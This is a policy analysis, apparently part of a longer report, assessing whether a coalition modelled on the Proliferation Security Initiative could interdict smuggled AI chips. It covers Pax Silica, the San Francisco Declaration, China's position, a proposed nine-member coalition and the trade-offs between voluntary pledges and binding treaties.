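Pax Silica, an existing coalition, does much less than a chip interdiction coalition would. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Bean counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as participants in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints.

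The signatories of the supply chain accord define "sensitive technologies" as those whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or cause other harms. They don't list any chips or name any hostile actors. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that they would work together to stop theft and smuggling, but the text is vaguer. It calls safeguarding the technologies "a shared endeavor" and reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce the signatories' "respective policies". PSI members, by contrast, promise to inspect and seize suspect cargo where their laws allow it.

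More details about Pax Silica may come later. Its participants have proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs, and discussed what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

One American project linked to the group does concern cargo. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes the "Silicon Highway", a proposed system that would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify risky shipments. Trusted cargo would clear customs faster. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a pilot contract in Panama worth up to $50 million, but as of 17 November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won it. Panama is also an odd place to look for AI chips, which mostly reach China by air through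 Asian hubs.

The declaration's ten signatories don't include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC, though both take part in the wider group. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named India as a member, but not Malaysia or Thailand. India also signed the declaration, although it has never endorsed the PSI.

Signing also brought little visible reward. The day after the ceremony, BIS released its new rule requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had both just signed. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers in Israel, another signatory, can't qualify for "authorized" status under the rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status.

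### How the two cases compare

| Part of the design | Weapons goods under the PSI | AI chips | Does the PSI's approach carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed contraband | Treaties restrict the weapons, and export control regimes list many of the parts | No international ban; national control lists only | No |
| Named targets | None in the Statement, but UN sanctions singled out North Korea and Iran | American rules name countries; a prohibited project could be anywhere, including in a member state | Partly: members can judge each shipment, but must first agree which projects to forbid |
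| Source states | Many, including some outside the PSI | Very few for the best chips and machines; China makes weaker ones | Partly: licensing at the source can do more of the work |
| Transit states | Any port or airport on the route | Mainly air hubs in Asia and the Gulf | Yes: contact points, training and exercises |
| Legal power | Customs law, flag-state consent and UN resolutions | Export and customs law | Partly: powers in ports do, boarding agreements hardly matter |
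| Intelligence | Tips between a few governments | Tips, plus makers' sales records and possibly location checks | Yes, if companies take part |
| Seized goods | The state keeps them or sends them back | The same choice, but chips are valuable and date quickly | Partly: members need a rule on the cost of delay |
| Holdouts | China, India, Indonesia and others | China, as buyer and producer, and any hub that profits from the trade | No |

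The PSI's working practices would transfer fairly well to chips. A customs officer who has practiced tracing a container of valves can learn to trace a pallet of servers, and the same duty officer could take calls about both. But a chip coalition would have no equivalent of the PSI's rule against the goods it intercepts, and China's position would be different.

### No rule makes a chip contraband

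The Statement of Interdiction Principles could stay vague because its drafters could rely on other rules. Belcher (2011), in the Council on Foreign Relations working paper *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, reports that the founders considered defining the banned materials themselves, but instead wrote only a generic phrase and relied on the export control regimes' existing lists. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had also barred most states from building them. Resolution 1540 then required every state to control the related goods.

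Chips differ less from weapons parts than from whole weapons. Belcher notes that the weapons treaties don't criminalise trade in dual-use materials, so a valve, like a chip, isn't contraband. But a customs officer can hold an unlisted valve under a catch-all control if it is going to a nuclear weapons programme, because states agree that most countries may not have such a programme. Training a large AI model is legal almost everywhere, so without a ban on some kind of training, a catch-all control has no forbidden end use to refer to.

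If a Thai customs officer finds 100 servers, containing 800 chips, relabelled for Shenzhen, the exporter may have broken American law, but the officer enforces Thai law. Thai customs might be able to delay the shipment briefly over a minor violation such as the false label, but Thailand would need its own rule to keep the servers.

The quickest such rule is a national permit, like the one Malaysia introduced in 2025. A government can adopt a permit system without waiting for others, but it can also drop the system or issue permits freely. A shared control list would make the rules more uniform, though someone would have to keep updating it. After the American controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips which, BIS found, offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. (Wassenaar could hardly keep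 such a list current, since Russia is a member and the group works by consensus.)

A list also doesn't settle who may buy. The United States has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while asking other governments to help stop smuggled ones. A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why Malaysia should hold up a chip bound for a Chinese city when Washington would license the sale of the same chip there. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security described the wider complaint as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington," in a remark quoted in Cytera's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China*.

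Under the 16-chip limit suggested by Scher and colleagues, customs officers would only have to check whether the delivery address was on a register of monitored facilities, which is easier than guessing what the buyer intended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that export rules can work this way, by listing permitted destinations instead of forbidden ones. A prohibited project would struggle to get onto the register, however it described itself.

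The limit is low, since 16 chips fill only two ordinary servers. But a smuggler could split 10,000 chips into 625 loads of 16, each within the limit, and combine them after delivery. Chips could also go to a registered site first and leave later. Officers would therefore need to know how many chips a buyer had already received, and inspectors would need to count the chips at registered sites.

Only the UN Security Council could quickly make such a rule binding on every state, as it did for weapons goods in 2004. China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution, so passing one would require agreement among them, which is currently missing.

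### If China stays outside

The PSI's founders deliberately left China out. Belcher reports that American officials thought China was unlikely to support the initiative and might cheat if it joined. The United States was also about to sanction Chinese firms for trading with North Korea. China's absence left a large gap in coverage around North Korea, but the PSI could still stop goods elsewhere because the customers were mostly weaker states.

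China would be the main customer for the chips. It also makes its own, so it could supply a project that the coalition wanted to cut off. If the coalition treated a Chinese laboratory as a prohibited project, members would be joining an embargo against one of their largest trading partners, which would hurt them more than stopping a container bound for Iran usually does.

China has ways to retaliate against a coalition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the American rule of November 2026. China had also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later that month. It could also restrict sales to other coalition members. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign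 ministry spokeswoman said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA.

A coalition without China could make chips more expensive and slower to reach China, mainly by controlling sales at the source. It couldn't enforce a ban on a project inside China. It also couldn't inspect shipments in Hong Kong, where many smuggled servers change hands, so members would have to stop the goods at an airport earlier on the route.

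The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but President Trump also said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but that agreement doesn't limit the training of AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement wouldn't change the competition between the two countries, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

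### If China and the United States agree

An agreement between the United States and China would change the coalition's purpose to keeping chips from third countries and hidden projects. Chinese customs officers would become some of its most useful partners. China could inspect goods in Hong Kong and license exports of its own chips and machines. A Security Council resolution would become possible, although Russia could still veto it.

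Interdiction would then matter mainly for making the ban last. Scher and colleagues guess that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that if the US and China agreed to a ban but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next country would reach the same point in a couple of years. These rough guesses date from 2025, but they imply that two years after signing, the agreement's value would depend heavily on what chips other countries could buy.

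Neither the United States nor China could determine from cargo searches whether the other was cheating. Each has chips on its own territory and makes or designs more, so either might be able to run a secret project without any shipment that a third country could stop. They would have to inspect each other's data centres, with interdiction as a secondary check.

The United States and Russia, though rivals, launched the voluntary Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006 and chaired it together, with a short statement of principles like the PSI's. Belcher says having two chairs partly reflected lessons from the PSI. Both governments feared nuclear terrorism, and the initiative targeted neither of them. A chip coalition would need a similar shared fear. Russia's break with the PSI in 2022 suggests that an unrelated conflict can easily end such cooperation.

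### A minimal coalition

This section describes the smallest coalition that might work, assuming that China stays outside and that members have agreed which chips and projects to control. No government has proposed this coalition, which would have nine members, two fewer than the PSI had at the start.

| Members | Why the coalition needs them | What they would promise | Laws they would use |
|---|---|---|---|
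| United States | Its companies design most AI chips, and it has the most intelligence on smuggling | To license exports to named data centres and share warnings about buyers | Export licences and end-use controls |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need | To check who is really behind an order, and refuse orders for a prohibited project | Export licences and catch-all controls |
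| The Netherlands and Japan | They make the key chipmaking machines | To refuse licences for machines, parts and servicing that would help a prohibited project | Export licences and controls on technical help |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates | Chips pass through their airports and sit in their data centres | To require permits for re-export, hold suspect cargo and let inspectors count chips | Trans-shipment powers, catch-all controls and data-centre rules |

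All of these except Taiwan have endorsed the PSI, and Taiwan has joined PSI-related interdictions, which means many of the necessary contacts already exist. Their legal powers are less certain. A catch-all control that applies only to weapons of mass destruction wouldn't cover an AI project, so a hub with such a law would have to amend it before it could keep a promise to seize chips.

The coalition most needs the states where chips are made, because smugglers can switch airports much more easily than chip factories. Vietnam, India and Indonesia would be sensible members to add next, since any of them could become a lax hub for smugglers if existing hubs tightened their controls.

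Each export licence would have a number and list the chips' serial numbers and the data centre due to receive them. If customs officers in Singapore, for example, found servers whose papers lacked a valid licence number, they would hold the cargo for up to 72 hours and ask the exporting state about it. The state would have 24 hours to answer. If it confirmed the licence, the officers would let the servers continue. If it said that the chips should be in Kuala Lumpur, they would seize them. If it didn't answer, they would release the cargo unless they had evidence of their own.

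The coalition could borrow the time limits in the American ship-boarding agreements, but apply them to the government that wants the cargo stopped. If that government didn't respond in time, the transit hub holding the goods could release them. A hub is more likely to cooperate if it doesn't have to hold goods indefinitely for a partner that has lost interest.

Members would also need to agree in advance who pays for mistakes. A shipment of 10,000 chips might be worth $500 million. Assuming for illustration that chips lose a quarter of their value in a year, each day of delay costs the owner about $340,000, and a three-day hold costs about $1 million. The state that asked for the hold should pay if its suspicion proves wrong. After a justified seizure, the hub could return the chips to the exporting state on condition that they don't go back to the same buyer.

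The coalition would also have to cover data-centre customers, since a prohibited project could rent chips that a company had received lawfully. The American rule of November 2026 already tries to cover these customers, and Malaysia's trade minister says data centres there will have to disclose their processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What the PSI teaches about non-binding groups

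Belcher and the National Institute for Public Policy both judged the PSI a success and looked for lessons in how it started. They wrote before most of the North Korean evidence was available, and the institute's study came from people who had helped create the initiative. So their advice is more useful as a guide to forming a similar coalition than as proof that one would work.

Belcher stresses that the United States approached Britain and Australia first, then other democracies likely to act, before showing everyone else a finished text. This avoided a weak compromise. A chip coalition could begin the same way with the source states, most of which are American allies. But it would also need whichever transit states smugglers use, even if they aren't like-minded.

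The United States added binding treaties with states whose compliance was less certain. These ship-boarding agreements averaged 11 pages, compared with a page and a half for the Statement, and they settled jurisdiction, the use of force and claims for damage. Belcher thinks the pledge made them easier to negotiate. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could sign similar chip agreements that specify the deadlines and payments.

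Bush announced the PSI before anyone had drafted its rules. Belcher calls the early announcement partly a bluff, intended to deter traffickers at once. Announcing a chip coalition this way could easily backfire, because anyone who expected a ban in six months would buy as many chips as possible in the meantime. Members should therefore have their licensing rules ready on the day they announce the coalition.

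She also warns that non-binding texts are harder to change than they look, because reopening one puts the whole agreement at risk. Chip controls have to change often, so the founding text should contain only the promises, with the list of chips in an annex that technical officials can revise.

Governments' attention to a coalition also fades. The National Institute for Public Policy saw signs of "initiative fatigue" by 2009, after the number of PSI exercises fell from nine in 2004 to five in 2008. Belcher thinks breaking a promise does more damage when a leader is personally involved, but that the effort can lose momentum when that leader leaves. Pax Silica is closely tied to one American administration, so it could lose momentum in the same way.

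Coalitions seem to do better with a narrow task. In January 2009 the United States and Israel agreed on measures against arms smuggling into Gaza, and by March the United States and eight partners had adopted a programme of action. The Global Maritime Partnership was a much broader idea, meant to cover piracy, terrorism, drugs, weapons and disaster relief. Almost four years after an American admiral proposed it, the institute found that it had no named partners and had held no meetings or exercises. Pax Silica has got further, but Bean notes that critics call it unfocused, and its agenda runs from minerals to the use of AI in industry. A chip coalition would probably do better as a separate group with a single task.

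Belcher recommends giving states tangible reasons to join, such as boats or legal help. A chip coalition could offer stronger incentives because its members control goods that almost every government wants. Reliable hubs could get licences faster or be exempted from needing them, much as in the Secure Chips Agreement. The United States has so far relied more on threats. According to The Vanguard USA, its Commerce Department says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or blacklisting companies.

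Two conclusions from studies of the PSI count against a chip coalition. Belcher thinks non-binding agreements suit issues on which consensus is already growing, but not those that need a controversial new reading of the law. The National Institute for Public Policy concluded that the one indispensable feature of the PSI model was a core group committed to acting on shared goals. There is no such consensus on AI chips, and American policy itself has moved between blocking sales to China and licensing them.

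### A voluntary start or binding duties

The best argument for starting with a voluntary pledge is speed. PSI members agreed on their principles about three months after Bush's speech, while the protocol that made it a crime to ship weapons materials took nearly five years after adoption to enter into force. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, it would grow nearly 80-fold before a chip treaty as slow as the protocol took effect.

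A pledge would let hubs start with a contact point and a few joint cases, and learn which laws they need to change. Some hubs would refuse a treaty that might oblige them to act against China. Belcher heard that at least a few PSI members would leave if the initiative became formal, though she calls this evidence anecdotal.

One argument for binding duties is that no international rule makes AI chips contraband, so a chip coalition would have no firm rules but its own. A pledge would be worth little if a member dropped it at the first large order, and a trading hub that did so could earn a great deal from business that stricter hubs had turned away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that it is difficult to design shared export controls that still work if a member later decides to break them.

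Binding duties would restrain the United States too. A government that amends its laws and offends China to stop H200 shipments takes a serious risk if the United States can license the same chips for export a month later. An agreement that barred members from selling to a prohibited project without the others' consent would reduce that risk. Even if China and the United States had agreed to a ban, neither would be likely to stop its own work based only on a pledge.

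Binding duties seem better for the source states from the outset. The minimal coalition has only five of them, they already license exports, and a single defector could supply a prohibited project by itself. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate a treaty, but parallel national laws could have much the same effect. It makes more sense for the hubs to start voluntarily and then sign bilateral agreements that give them easier access to chips in return for permits, holds and inspections. The suppliers could enforce those agreements without a court by delaying the next shipment to a hub that had stopped cooperating.
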